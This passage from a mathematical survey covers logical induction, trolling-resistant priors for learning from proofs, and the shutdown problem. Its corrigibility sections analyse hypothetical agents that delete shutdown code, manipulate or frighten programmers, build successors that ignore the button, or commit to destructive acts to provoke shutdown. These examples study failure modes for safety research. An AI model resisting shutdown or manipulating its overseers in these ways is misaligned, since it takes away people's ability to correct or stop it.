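The pi example contains most of the proof for statistical patterns (4). A similar argument shows that the market can price theorems accurately before the theorem prover proves them. Suppose an efficient program writes down one theorem a day, and the proofs get longer so quickly that the prover falls further behind. The market's price for the nth theorem on day n still converges to $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

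A slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 illustrates approximate coherence (3). On day n, the market has a price for each of the three outputs on input n. If the three prices kept adding up to $1.05, a trader could sell one share of each and pay out exactly $1 later. The sum therefore converges to $1, even if nobody can run the program in time to see which output is right.

The trader for non-dogmatism (6) works because exploitation requires large gains in only some plausible worlds. Suppose the axioms don't refute a sentence, but its price sinks towards zero. The trader spends up to 50 cents on one share when the price is below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when it is below 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. The sentence is always true in some plausible world, and every share is worth $1 there. The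 price therefore can't converge to zero.

Uniform non-dogmatism (7) extends this to infinite lists of axioms, such as those of standard set theory. As long as the axioms are consistent, a logical inductor gives the whole list a positive probability in the limit. If each axiom instead had an independent probability of one half, the probability that all were true would be zero.

For universal inductivity (8), Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols to the language that the axioms don't constrain, and use them to represent a sequence of observations. In the limit, the market gives every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's ideal predictor does. The reverse isn't true, so the limiting prices do strictly better by this measure.

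Approximate Bayesianism (9) needs conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. Early on, this ratio can be far above 100%. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, it is 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 100%. They prove that the capped probabilities are a logical inductor for the original axioms plus B, so all the other guarantees apply to them too. Introspection (10) and self-trust (11) also follow from the criterion.

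All of this depends on the formal versions of the conditions. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm achieves some of them, for example where errors vanish only slowly. They add in the 2017 version that how the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent. The proofs show that bad prices can't last, but they give little sense of how one discovery about numbers should change the probability of another.

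### What a limit implies for a finite reasoner

Almost every guarantee above is about what happens eventually. A common objection is that we can infer very little from such guarantees about any reasoner that runs for a finite time.

*Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. We could set every price to zero on day 23, or replace the prices on the first billion days with nonsense. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day.

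No program can compute how long we would have to wait, either. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. To test whether a sentence is a theorem, we could search for a proof while also searching for a margin that the price falls outside after the computed day. If the sentence isn't a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below $1, so the second search succeeds. One of the two searches would always finish, so we could decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do.

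The specific algorithm offers more protection than the criterion, because the pool's gains stay below $1 and its other losses stay within $2. Trader k with a budget of b dollars therefore gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 3 with a budget of $5, the limit is $768, or about 1,900 digits of pi at 40 cents each. For trader 100 with a budget of $1, it is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. Most useful strategies probably come much later than number 100 in a list of all programs, so these limits help little in practice.

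Garrabrant and colleagues concede most of this. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and say its running time is abysmal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no effective estimates of how much computation a task will take.

"Logical Induction" defends its algorithm by comparing it with Solomonoff's predictor, which is uncomputable but whose basic idea of combining many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in practical machine learning. Logical induction might be useful in a similar way. The paper suggests trying it on a narrow subject with a limited set of very fast traders and approximate prices, and says that only experiments can show whether this would work.

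The objection seems decisive against using the criterion to certify a real system, but it does not affect the proof that the twelve conditions are compatible.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way for a program to assign probabilities to what another program will do before it can prove anything about that program. But the first program may have to make a single decision now, and the logical induction criterion doesn't constrain the probabilities it assigns now.

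*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models without taking a limit. It starts with a finite set of statements whose logical relations are known, and treats the model's probabilities as prices. The model's score is the largest profit a trader could guarantee with a portfolio of at most one share in total. If a model gives 60% to a claim and 60% to its negation, a trader can sell half a share of each for 60 cents in total and pay out 50 cents whichever is true, so the score is 0.1. The approach also counts it as a fault if a model's probability changes when someone rephrases the question.

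This gives a definite number for a finite system, which the logical induction criterion can't. However, it only tests a model against logical relations that somebody has already worked out, so it leaves out much of the original problem, which was to form sensible beliefs before those relations are known.

### The five conditions left over

The previous section's theorems rule out Gaifman inductivity (13) for logical inductors, but they come fairly close to it. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor will by day n give a probability close to 1 to the claim that no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic. But non-dogmatism keeps it from becoming certain, even in the limit, that no proof of any length does so.

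The logical induction algorithm fails efficiency (14) because it searches for its prices by brute force. It also fails decision rationality (15) because users can't direct its computation toward the claims they care about, such as those related to Goldbach's conjecture.

It is less clear whether logical induction handles counterpossible questions (16) well. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false could have given a sensible answer about elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has been proved, strict logic allows any answer. A logical inductor has to set prices that allow for the theorem's falsehood until the prover rules it out. Those prices may well be reasonable, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no proof that they are. In the limit, the theorem's negation gets probability 0, so conditioning on it gives no useful answer.

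"Logical Induction" claims only weak success on old evidence (17). New traders keep joining the pool, and they can find patterns in facts that have been public for years. This is a little like general relativity gaining support from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about. But unlike Einstein, who had to think of his theory, the algorithm finds its "theories" only by going through every efficient program in turn.

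### From beliefs to choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities fails as a way to make decisions, because the agent has to judge what would happen if it took an option that it isn't going to take. This problem of counterfactuals is closely related to condition 16. Occasionally choosing at random would help, but they don't think that rationality should require an agent to randomize.

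They start with choices instead. An agent faces a series of decision problems. In each one it picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two requirements:

1. In the long run, its estimates are no higher than its rewards on average.
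2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It has to follow the hypothesis's recommendations in enough rounds to show that the rewards fall short of the promises, by a total that grows without limit.

For example, suppose the agent can either take a sure payment x, which changes from round to round, or bet on a far binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, and its estimate must rise to at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis also passes its tests. Similar hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push the agent's estimate up to 0.5.

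By the first requirement, the agent must then actually earn at least the larger of x and 0.5 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it must bet when x is below 0.5 and take the payment when x is above 0.5, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare.

The theory also covers a problem that an agent who knows every logical fact can't solve. The first option pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent who could work out its own choice in advance would contradict itself, because it would always prefer the option it doesn't choose. Under the new theory, the agent learns from experience that the second option pays 0 whenever it takes it, and settles on the first.

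Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can meet both requirements by running an auction. In each round, the hypothesis with the highest bid makes the choice, pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so those that earn less than they promised lose influence. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited sum, so one that has lost its wealth can always bid again.

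This is progress towards an agent that makes good decisions with limited computing power, but it doesn't meet condition 15. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a theory of how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing time on any problem "cannot exist". Their agents learn to choose well only in the limit, so the objection about finite reasoners applies to them too. The theory also doesn't require coherent beliefs about logic, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

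## How a changed model of learning from proofs removed an impossibility

A logical inductor responds to a new proof by setting prices that no efficient trader can exploit, not by updating with Bayes' theorem. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant also looked for a reasoner that treats a proof as ordinary Bayesian evidence. In *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1*, Demski reports that none of their candidates did. Each had one rule for conditioning on a sentence and another for learning a newly proved one.

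Paul Christiano had run into the same problem, which he called the paradox of ignorance. Two agents with the same prior want to know whether F(x) holds for every x. They have a machine that computes F(x) for any x but takes longer as x grows. The agent with more computing power has already proved all the small cases, so it learns nothing from the machine's results on them and has to wait for the large ones. The weaker agent can treat each small case as new evidence, so it may become confident of the general claim sooner.

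Demski's main argument in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* is about reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not, on reflection, replace its own way of reasoning. If an agent can foresee that a proof will lead it to beliefs that it does not now think the proof would justify, it has a reason to rewrite itself before it sees the proof. Bayesian updating seems to remove that reason, because the agent's beliefs after seeing the proof are the ones it already held conditional on the proof.

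The goal comes to five conditions on a reasoner's beliefs about arithmetic:

1. A program computes the probabilities to any accuracy requested.
2. The probabilities respect propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not".
3. No theorem has probability 0.
4. The reasoner learns by Bayesian updating on theorems as people prove them to it.
5. Nobody can push the probability of an unsettled sentence as high or as low as they like by choosing which theorems to prove.

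Condition 2 does not require the reasoner to recognize theorems of arithmetic, so the reasoner can assign a probability of 30% to a theorem it has not yet seen proved. Without condition 1, the list would be easy to satisfy, because a reasoner that starts out certain of every theorem has nothing to learn from proofs.

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* constructs a prior that meets a version of conditions 1 to 4 in which the reasoner updates on "the axioms prove t" instead of on t itself. Demski had not shown that the reasoner's beliefs would converge. He later proved that all priors of this kind fail condition 5.

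### Steering a reasoner with true statements

In the simplest version of the proof, due mainly to Garrabrant, the reasoner updates on the theorems themselves. The proof starts with any sentence x that the axioms leave undecided and whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Some theorem t has a probability of at most one half given x. Suppose instead that every theorem had a higher one. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would be below one half. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by comparing each probability with one half, and no program can do that.
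2. Because t is a theorem, "x implies t" is a theorem too. Learning it excludes the case where x is true and t is false. This removes at least half of the probability of x and none of the probability of not-x, so the odds on x fall by at least half.
3. Conditions 1 to 3 still hold after the update, so the same trick works again with a new theorem.

Suppose x starts at 50%, and t has probability one half given x. Then "x and t" has 25%, "x and not t" has 25%, and "not x" has 50%. Learning "x implies t" rules out "x and not t" and leaves x with 25 parts out of 75, or one third. Ten such updates lower the odds of x from even to at most 1 to 1,024, a probability below 0.1%.

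Applying the same trick to not-x pushes the probability of x back up. This means finding a theorem t whose probability is at most one half given not-x, and teaching the reasoner "if not x, then t". Each such lesson at least doubles the odds on x. If the odds start at 1 to 1,024, twenty lessons raise them to at least 1,024 to 1. The steering stops only if some lesson takes the probability of x to 0 or 1. That outcome is no better, because the reasoner is then permanently certain about a question that the axioms leave open.

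Allowing for rounding does not avoid the problem here either. With a margin for error, step 1 still gives one theorem with a probability of at most 0.6 given x, and a second with a probability of at most 0.6 given x and the first theorem. Their conjunction is also a theorem, and its probability given x is at most 0.36.

Demski calls the person who chooses the proofs a troll. The troll never lies, and each lesson looks reasonable. Demski compares the lessons to the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, and people who find the result absurd may come to doubt the axiom.

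The downward trick also works when x is a theorem that the reasoner has not yet seen proved, so it is a problem even if beliefs about undecidable sentences matter little. A troll could push the reasoner's probability for x below 0.1% the day before somebody proves it.

Demski sketched a proof that the troll doesn't have to search for suitable theorems. It can go through all theorems t in any order and teach "x implies t" for each. After n lessons, the part of x's probability that survives is the probability that x and the first n theorems are all true. If this levelled off above 0, it would eventually be so close to its limit that all the remaining theorems together had a probability above 0.6, given x and the theorems so far. Each theorem would then have a probability above 0.6 under the same condition, and a program could again separate theorems from refutable sentences. The surviving part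 must therefore shrink to 0.

So a reasoner cannot protect itself just by getting good at predicting the troll's next proof. Demski was less worried about hostile people than about the reasoner's own theorem prover, which might happen to find proofs in a misleading order.

### Eisenstat's prior

Updating on "the axioms prove t" does not prevent trolling, though the proof of this is a little longer. Demski left open whether some other extra information would help. Sam Eisenstat found some that does, and Demski presented the solution in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

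Give every sentence a positive weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Then build an endless list of sentences:

1. Draw a sentence at random according to the weights.
2. If it contradicts the sentences already on the list by propositional logic alone, discard it and draw again. Otherwise add it to the list.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of x is the chance that x appears anywhere on the list. At every stage the list still allows x or its negation, so one of the two is certain to appear eventually.

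This process samples sentences the way Demski's 2012 prior does, except that it checks only propositional logic. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as the sequence of sentences the reasoner will be shown. When somebody proves t at step n, the reasoner updates on the event "sentence number n is t". In practice, it writes t in position n and continues the random draws from there.

The Monty Hall problem shows how much this distinction can matter. A prize is behind one of three doors, and you pick door 1. The host, who always opens a losing door that you did not pick, opens door 3. If you update only on the fact that door 3 has no prize, doors 1 and 2 each get probability one half. If you update on the fact that the host showed you door 3, door 2 gets two thirds, which is correct.

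Under Eisenstat's prior, as long as the sentences shown so far don't settle x, the next sentence drawn is x with probability at least x's weight. The probability of x therefore can't fall below that weight, and by the same reasoning it can't rise above 1 minus the weight of not-x. If both weights are 0.1, the probability of x stays between 10% and 90% whatever the troll proves.

A small example shows how the two kinds of update differ. Suppose x and not-x each have a weight of 0.1, ten unrelated theorems and their negations share the other 0.8 equally, and all other sentences have negligible weight. The probability of x starts at 50%. The troll then teaches "x implies t" for each of the ten theorems. If the reasoner updates on the sentences alone, the probability of x falls to 1 in 1,025. If it updates on having been shown them, the probability falls only to about 17.5%. Each lesson lowers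 the probability of x only because "not t" might come up before x and rule it out. More lessons add more sentences that could do this, but their combined weight can't exceed 1.

Eisenstat changed the formal version of condition 4 and kept the other conditions. The evidence is now "sentence number n was t" instead of "t" or "t is provable". The old proof fails at step 2, which requires that learning a sentence removes the cases where that sentence is false and leaves the proportions among the other cases unchanged. Being shown a sentence at a particular moment can also change those proportions.

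The prior is still computable to any accuracy. A program can check propositional consistency with truth tables, and it can estimate roughly how many draws it will take for a sentence x or its negation to appear. If x and not-x each have a weight of 0.1, each draw has at least a 10% chance of producing whichever of them is still allowed. After 50 draws, the chance that neither has appeared is at most about 0.5%, so simulating the first 50 draws gives the probability of x to within that margin.

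Eisenstat also proved that the reasoner's beliefs converge, and that the limit depends only on which sentences it is eventually shown, not on their order. Suppose x and not-x each have weight 0.1. Some finite set of sentences includes both and leaves a total weight of only 0.001 outside it. After some point, the reasoner has seen every logical relation within this set that it will ever be shown. If it is later shown a sentence such as "y implies x", with y outside the set, this has little effect, because x or not-x will come up before y at least 99% of the time. If the reasoner is eventually shown every theorem of Peano arithmetic, its beliefs in the limit are fully coherent with the axioms.

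### What the prior cannot learn

The guarantee protects some sentences better than others. Because the weights add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For all the others, the guarantee allows the probability to fall below 1%. More generally, for any fixed margin, only finitely many sentences are guaranteed to stay that far from 0. This is especially awkward for infinite families of similar sentences, such as "F(0)", "F(1)", "F(2)", since nothing about arithmetic justifies protecting the early members better than the later ones. Because the probabilities converge, a troll can't keep any sentence's probability swinging widely forever, but the probability of a sentence with a tiny weight may swing a long way before it settles.

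A more serious problem is that the prior has a fixed and rather silly model of where its evidence comes from. It treats the next sentence as a fresh random draw, however one-sided the earlier ones were, so updating never leads to the conclusion that a troll is selecting the proofs. Demski (2020), in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, calls the prior "dumb" because it involves no search for hidden rules behind the evidence and assumes that any general law will be stated outright at some point. New evidence shifts its probabilities only a little, and Demski suspects that this is what keeps them computable.

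The same essay sketches an argument that a smarter prior would run into the old difficulty. In it, a listener hears a series of statements from a speaker it takes to be honest. The listener has computable beliefs and never gives a claim and its negation a total probability above 100%. Its hypotheses include, for every program that lists sentences, the possibility that the speaker is running that program.

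One such program lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic. If the speaker's statements keep matching its output, the listener eventually assigns a probability above 50% to this hypothesis. The listener then also assigns a probability above 50% to each theorem eventually being announced. Since the listener believes whatever the speaker says, it must already give every theorem a probability above 50% and every refutable sentence a probability below 50%. If these beliefs were computable, a program could use them to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. The beliefs therefore can't be computable.

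Eisenstat's prior avoids this because its list eventually contains x or not-x for every sentence x. It therefore gives probability 0 to the hypothesis that the speaker will announce only theorems.

Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and says that the definition of a rich set of hypotheses may need repair. Some readers questioned whether honesty caused the problem. One argued that it comes from asking the listener to reason now about everything an endless process will ever say. Demski replied that, as research, the result would be better framed as a negative result about giving Eisenstat's prior a richer way to learn. It doesn't directly show that every prior with such a set of hypotheses can be trolled.

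Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, had already tried to add pattern learning while keeping computability. Appel's version also draws programs at random, and each program is a proposed rule that accepts or rejects lists of sentences within a time limit. The procedure discards a program if it runs over time, rejects the list so far, or rejects both x and not-x as the next entry. When the surviving programs disagree about the next entry, the procedure chooses between x and not-x with odds set by the total weight of the programs on each side, then discards the programs on the losing side. Rules that hold in arithmetic should survive and gain influence.

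Appel calls the case for these properties "handwaving" and later noticed a gap in it. A correct rule can force the random list to reject both x and not-x, and the procedure then discards it. The reasoner may therefore expect a rule that has always held to fail one day. Appel suggested a possible repair but did not work it out.

### Whether the updating has to be Bayesian

The trolling theorem also led Demski to question condition 4, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*. GLS-coherence, the condition behind his earlier prior, requires beliefs to agree with GLS so that updating on "x is provable" makes the reasoner accept x. GLS is a logic of provability that includes the principle "if x is provable, then x is true". Unlike arithmetic, it has a program that decides what follows from it.

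One of his doubts is that the reasoner can imagine its future self holding a proof of x without x being provable. The prior alone doesn't connect holding a proof to provability, so the designer would have to connect the reasoner's own theorem prover to its beliefs by hand. The reasoner's trust in that prover then wouldn't automatically extend to other theorem provers, which Demski had hoped to avoid.

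He has a larger doubt about the argument from reflective consistency, which he thinks confused two kinds of endorsement. An agent has Bayes-endorsement if its beliefs after seeing some evidence will equal its present probabilities conditional on that evidence. It has plan-endorsement if it now approves of the plans it will choose based on its later beliefs. An agent without plan-endorsement has a reason to rewrite itself, but an agent can have plan-endorsement without Bayes-endorsement.

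For example, suppose a mathematician expects to see a proof of a lemma tomorrow and wonders how it will affect her belief in x. She trusts her future judgement completely, so if she learned today what probability she would give x tomorrow, she would adopt it. But she can't predict the result of a night's calculation. She thinks she is equally likely to end up at 80% or 40%, so today her probability for x given the lemma is 60%. Tomorrow's figure will differ from 60% either way, which violates Bayes-endorsement. She still has no reason to prevent the change, because she would accept either figure if she knew it.

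Demski shows that full deference of this kind implies plan-endorsement. It implies Bayes-endorsement only if the present self knows exactly how the future self will react to the evidence, which a reasoner with limited computing power often can't. He concludes that "we don't need" Bayes-endorsement. He instead suggests a very simple prior whose only real structure is deference to some good, possibly non-Bayesian, method of learning from proofs, though he doesn't construct one.

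## The five shutdown conditions and why utility indifference fails

Reflective consistency matters for an agent's goals as much as for its beliefs. Suppose programmers build an agent to make paperclips and add code that shuts it down when someone presses a button. An agent that can read and edit its own program will work out that this code leads to fewer paperclips and delete it. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, concludes that the programmers have to change what the agent wants, so that it would add the shutdown code itself if the code were missing.

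Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a goal with this property. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it. Informally, they ask for at least four things. A corrigible agent should:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the damage;
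- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

Even if deception is penalized, an agent with a mistaken goal still gains if its programmers believe the goal is right, so it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to build a machine that runs such a search, even if we expect the search to fail. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist correction, and started with shutdown because it is the crudest kind of correction.

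Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares didn't expect anyone to attach shutdown buttons to real machines. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they now wish they had called the shutdown problem something like the "preference-learning problem". The underlying question is how an agent can let one more observation change its preferences without trying to control that observation.

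### A three-step model

The formal model is very small:

1. The agent takes a first action, such as starting a project or blocking access to the button.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a final action, such as shutting down or carrying on.

The agent assigns a probability to each observation given each first action. It chooses its final action to maximize a utility function U, given everything that has happened. It chooses its first action to maximize the expected value of U, taking into account how it will choose its final action.

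The programmers build U from two other utility functions. The normal utility, N, is their first attempt to describe what they want from the agent, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility, S, rewards the agent for shutting down safely. Soares and colleagues ask for a U that meets at least five conditions:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
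3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes N.

The first four conditions are easy to meet without the fifth. An agent could get utility 1 for doing nothing and then shutting down, whether or not the button is pressed, and 0 for everything else. It would leave the button alone, build no successors and always shut down. It would also do nothing useful, so the difficulty is in combining the first four conditions with useful work.

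### Why a fixed reward fails

The simplest idea is to set U equal to N if nobody presses the button, and give the agent a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the probability of a press is 0.5. The expected utility of the default action is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, or 5 + 0.5c.

Suppose the agent can try to talk its programmers out of pressing the button. The effort lowers the normal value from 10 to 9 and the probability of a press to 0.1. The expected utility is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c, which is higher than the default whenever the reward c is below 7.75. If c is 5, for example, manipulation has an expected utility of 8.6, compared with 7.5 for the default.

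If the reward is too high, the agent wants to be shut down. Suppose it can frighten the programmers instead, which also lowers the normal value to 9 but raises the probability that they press the button to 0.9. Frightening them is worth 0.9 + 0.9c, which beats the default whenever c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press it.

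Any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 removes both incentives, but the range shrinks when manipulation lowers the normal value by less. If either kind of manipulation lowers the normal value by 0.1 instead of 1, the reward has to be between 9.775 and 10.025. If manipulation barely lowers the normal value, the reward has to be almost exactly 10, the value of carrying on.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same pattern in a simulated car factory run by an agent. The factory has a button that is meant to end the production of petrol cars, and the agent can give up some production to lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car built before the press. Holtman tried seven rewards, from 0.5 to 3.5, for each electric car built after it. The agent lobbied for a later press when this reward was below 2, for an earlier press when it was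 above 2, and not at all when it was exactly 2.

The programmers can't fix the right reward for shutdown in advance because the agent's prospects change. Suppose they set it at 10. If the agent wins the lottery, carrying on may be worth 1,000, and it will want to protect itself from shutdown. After a serious setback, carrying on may be worth only 2, and it will want someone to press the button. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a fixed reward can balance the two options for a single moment, but not much longer.

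### Making the agent indifferent

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already proposed a correction that adjusts to the agent's prospects. In the original scenario, a guard can blow up an AI, and the AI would normally try to take control of the explosives first. The detonation depends on a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always lets the explosives go off when the guard triggers them. The correction makes the AI value both results of the measurement equally, so it gains nothing by interfering.

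Utility indifference changes the AI's values and leaves its beliefs accurate. A designer could instead try to convince the AI that nobody will ever press the button, but Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, warns that false beliefs in a very capable AI could have unpredictable and dangerous effects.

Soares and colleagues adapt the idea to their three-step model. If nobody presses the button, U = N. If somebody does, U = S + f, where the correction f depends only on the first action:

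f = (expected N if nobody presses the button) − (expected S if somebody does).

The first term compensates the agent for what it loses when somebody presses the button, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second term cancels whatever the agent would gain from the shutdown utility, so the agent has no reason to cause a press either.

We can calculate f even though its definition looks circular, since f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. When the agent chooses its final action, f is already fixed, so it adds the same number to every option and doesn't change which one is best. After a press the agent therefore maximizes S, and we can calculate f from that. This also shows that the agent meets condition 1, as long as S rewards shutting down.

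Let V be the expected normal utility of a possible first action if nobody presses the button. If somebody does press it, the agent expects S plus V minus the expected value of S, which is also V. If p is the probability of a press, the action's total expected utility is (1 − p)V + pV = V, which doesn't depend on p.

In the earlier example, the default action is now worth 10 and both kinds of manipulation are worth 9, however much they change the probability of a press, so the agent chooses the default. More generally, it takes the same first action as an agent that maximizes N and is certain that nobody will press the button. If nobody does, its final action also maximizes N. Soares and colleagues conclude that the agent meets condition 5 on a suitable interpretation.

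The agent will never sacrifice any of V to change the probability of a press, but it can still violate conditions 2 and 3 by manipulating the button in ways that raise V.

### Disobedient successors

Soares and colleagues first describe a problem with condition 4. In their example, an agent starting a construction project has to write software for the heavy machinery. It can write software that safely stops the machines when someone presses the button, or slightly cheaper software that ignores the button. The numbers below are illustrative.

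| | Obedient machines | Disobedient machines |
|---|---|---|
| Expected N if nobody presses the button | 9.99 | 10 |
| Expected S if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| Total utility after a press | 9.99 | 10 |

Machines that keep running after a press are disastrous under S. But the correction rises by enough to offset the loss, so the agent chooses the disobedient machines to gain 0.01 in normal utility. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in normal utility and however large the loss in shutdown utility. When someone presses the button, the agent will still do its best to shut down, but by then it may be unable to control the machines.

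Arbital traces the problem to the second term of the correction, which subtracts the shutdown utility, and offers the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". By the same reasoning, an agent that can edit its own program will delete the shutdown code if doing so saves even a little effort.

The agent also neglects its future in less dramatic ways. Even if it is 99% sure that somebody will press the button tonight, it will start a project that is useless, or even dangerous, unless the agent finishes it tomorrow. Armstrong accepts that an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", though possibly an undesirable one.

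Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the problem of disobedient successors. Armstrong seems less confident, and lists subagents that lack the updating mechanism among the issues that "a small tweak" might resolve.

### Pressing the button after bad luck

In the other failure, the agent gets 10 units of normal utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can either watch the coin or build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

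If the agent watches and the programmers' decision doesn't depend on the coin, the agent's expected utility is 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. The correction then raises the agent's expected utility after a press to 10. Building the arm therefore has an expected utility of 10, so the agent builds it and violates condition 3.

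It can violate condition 2 in a similar way. Suppose an arm is already set up to press the button when the coin lands heads. The button then stays unpressed only on tails, so leaving the arm in place is worth 0, while removing it is worth 5.

The earlier proof doesn't rule out these actions because they don't lower V. The arm raises V from 5 to 10 by removing tails from the cases in which nobody presses the button. The agent acts as if its commitment to press the button after bad luck could prevent it. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used to criticize a theory of rational choice.

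The same incentive is harmless with a robot arm and a coin but could be disastrous elsewhere. An agent could buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and arrange for the button to be pressed unless it wins. If it can't reach the button, it could commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that its programmers press the button for it. And if the programmers are likely to shut it down after what it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to change the programmers.

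Arbital describes a similar problem with a proposal that gives normal and shutdown utility fixed weights of 75% and 25%. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the shutdown button if and only if the asteroid hits. The agent then plans as if the chance of an impact were 25%.

Soares and colleagues think counterfactual reasoning may fix this failure. Suppose the coin has landed tails and the arm has pressed the button. If the button had stayed unpressed, the coin would still show tails, and the agent would still have nothing. An agent whose compensation is based on that counterfactual outcome gains nothing from the arm.

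Armstrong's 2010 version already works roughly like this. It compares only worlds with the same history up to the chance event that decides whether the shutdown succeeds. If the arm presses the button after tails, all of those worlds contain tails, so the compensation is 0 and building the arm is worth only 5. The coin example is therefore an objection to one way of calculating the correction. The problem of successors looks harder to fix. Soares and colleagues say that compensating the agent for damage to its shutdown behaviour seems fairly central to indifference.

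### What "otherwise" means

The proofs cover utility functions that equal N if nobody presses the button and S plus the correction if somebody does. They apply to any N and S as long as the agent has a suitable action available, such as building slightly cheaper machines that ignore the button. Soares and colleagues suspect that no simple combination of this kind can meet all five conditions, but they don't prove it. They also don't prove that the five conditions are inconsistent. They report a "tension" between conditions 4 and 5 and ask how to formalize the two.

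Much of the tension comes from the word "otherwise" in condition 5. It could mean "unless somebody has pressed the button", in which case the agent must act exactly like a maximizer of N until someone presses it. If building disobedient machines scores 0.01 higher on N, condition 5 requires the agent to build them and condition 4 forbids it. Soares and colleagues call this "direct opposition". On this reading, no choice of U can satisfy both conditions unless we consider only situations where obedient successors never score lower on N than disobedient ones.

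"Otherwise" could also mean "as far as the other four conditions allow". The agent would then put obedience first and maximize N with whatever resources remain. This removes the direct contradiction, but the agent may do very little useful work. It can never be completely certain that its successors will obey, so it could spend almost all its resources on repeatedly checking them. Soares and colleagues reject preserving shutdown behaviour "at all costs" for this reason.

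A compromise would limit how much normal utility the agent gives up to keep its machines obedient. If the limit were 5 units, for example, the agent would build obedient machines when it would lose 0.01 units by doing so, and disobedient ones when it would lose 6. This weakens both conditions, and nothing on the list indicates what the limit should be. Anyone who wants to prove a theorem about the list has to choose a reading first, and choosing the strict one more or less settles the answer.

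Yudkowsky and Soares add that mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, attended MIRI workshops on the problem, and that nobody had a really good idea. This is some evidence that the problem is hard, but it is weak evidence that the conditions conflict, as was the year of failed attempts on logical uncertainty. Holtman has since claimed a construction that meets all five shutdown conditions, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims one that meets conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5, with an extension for condition 4.

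### Deception, repair and the missing conditions

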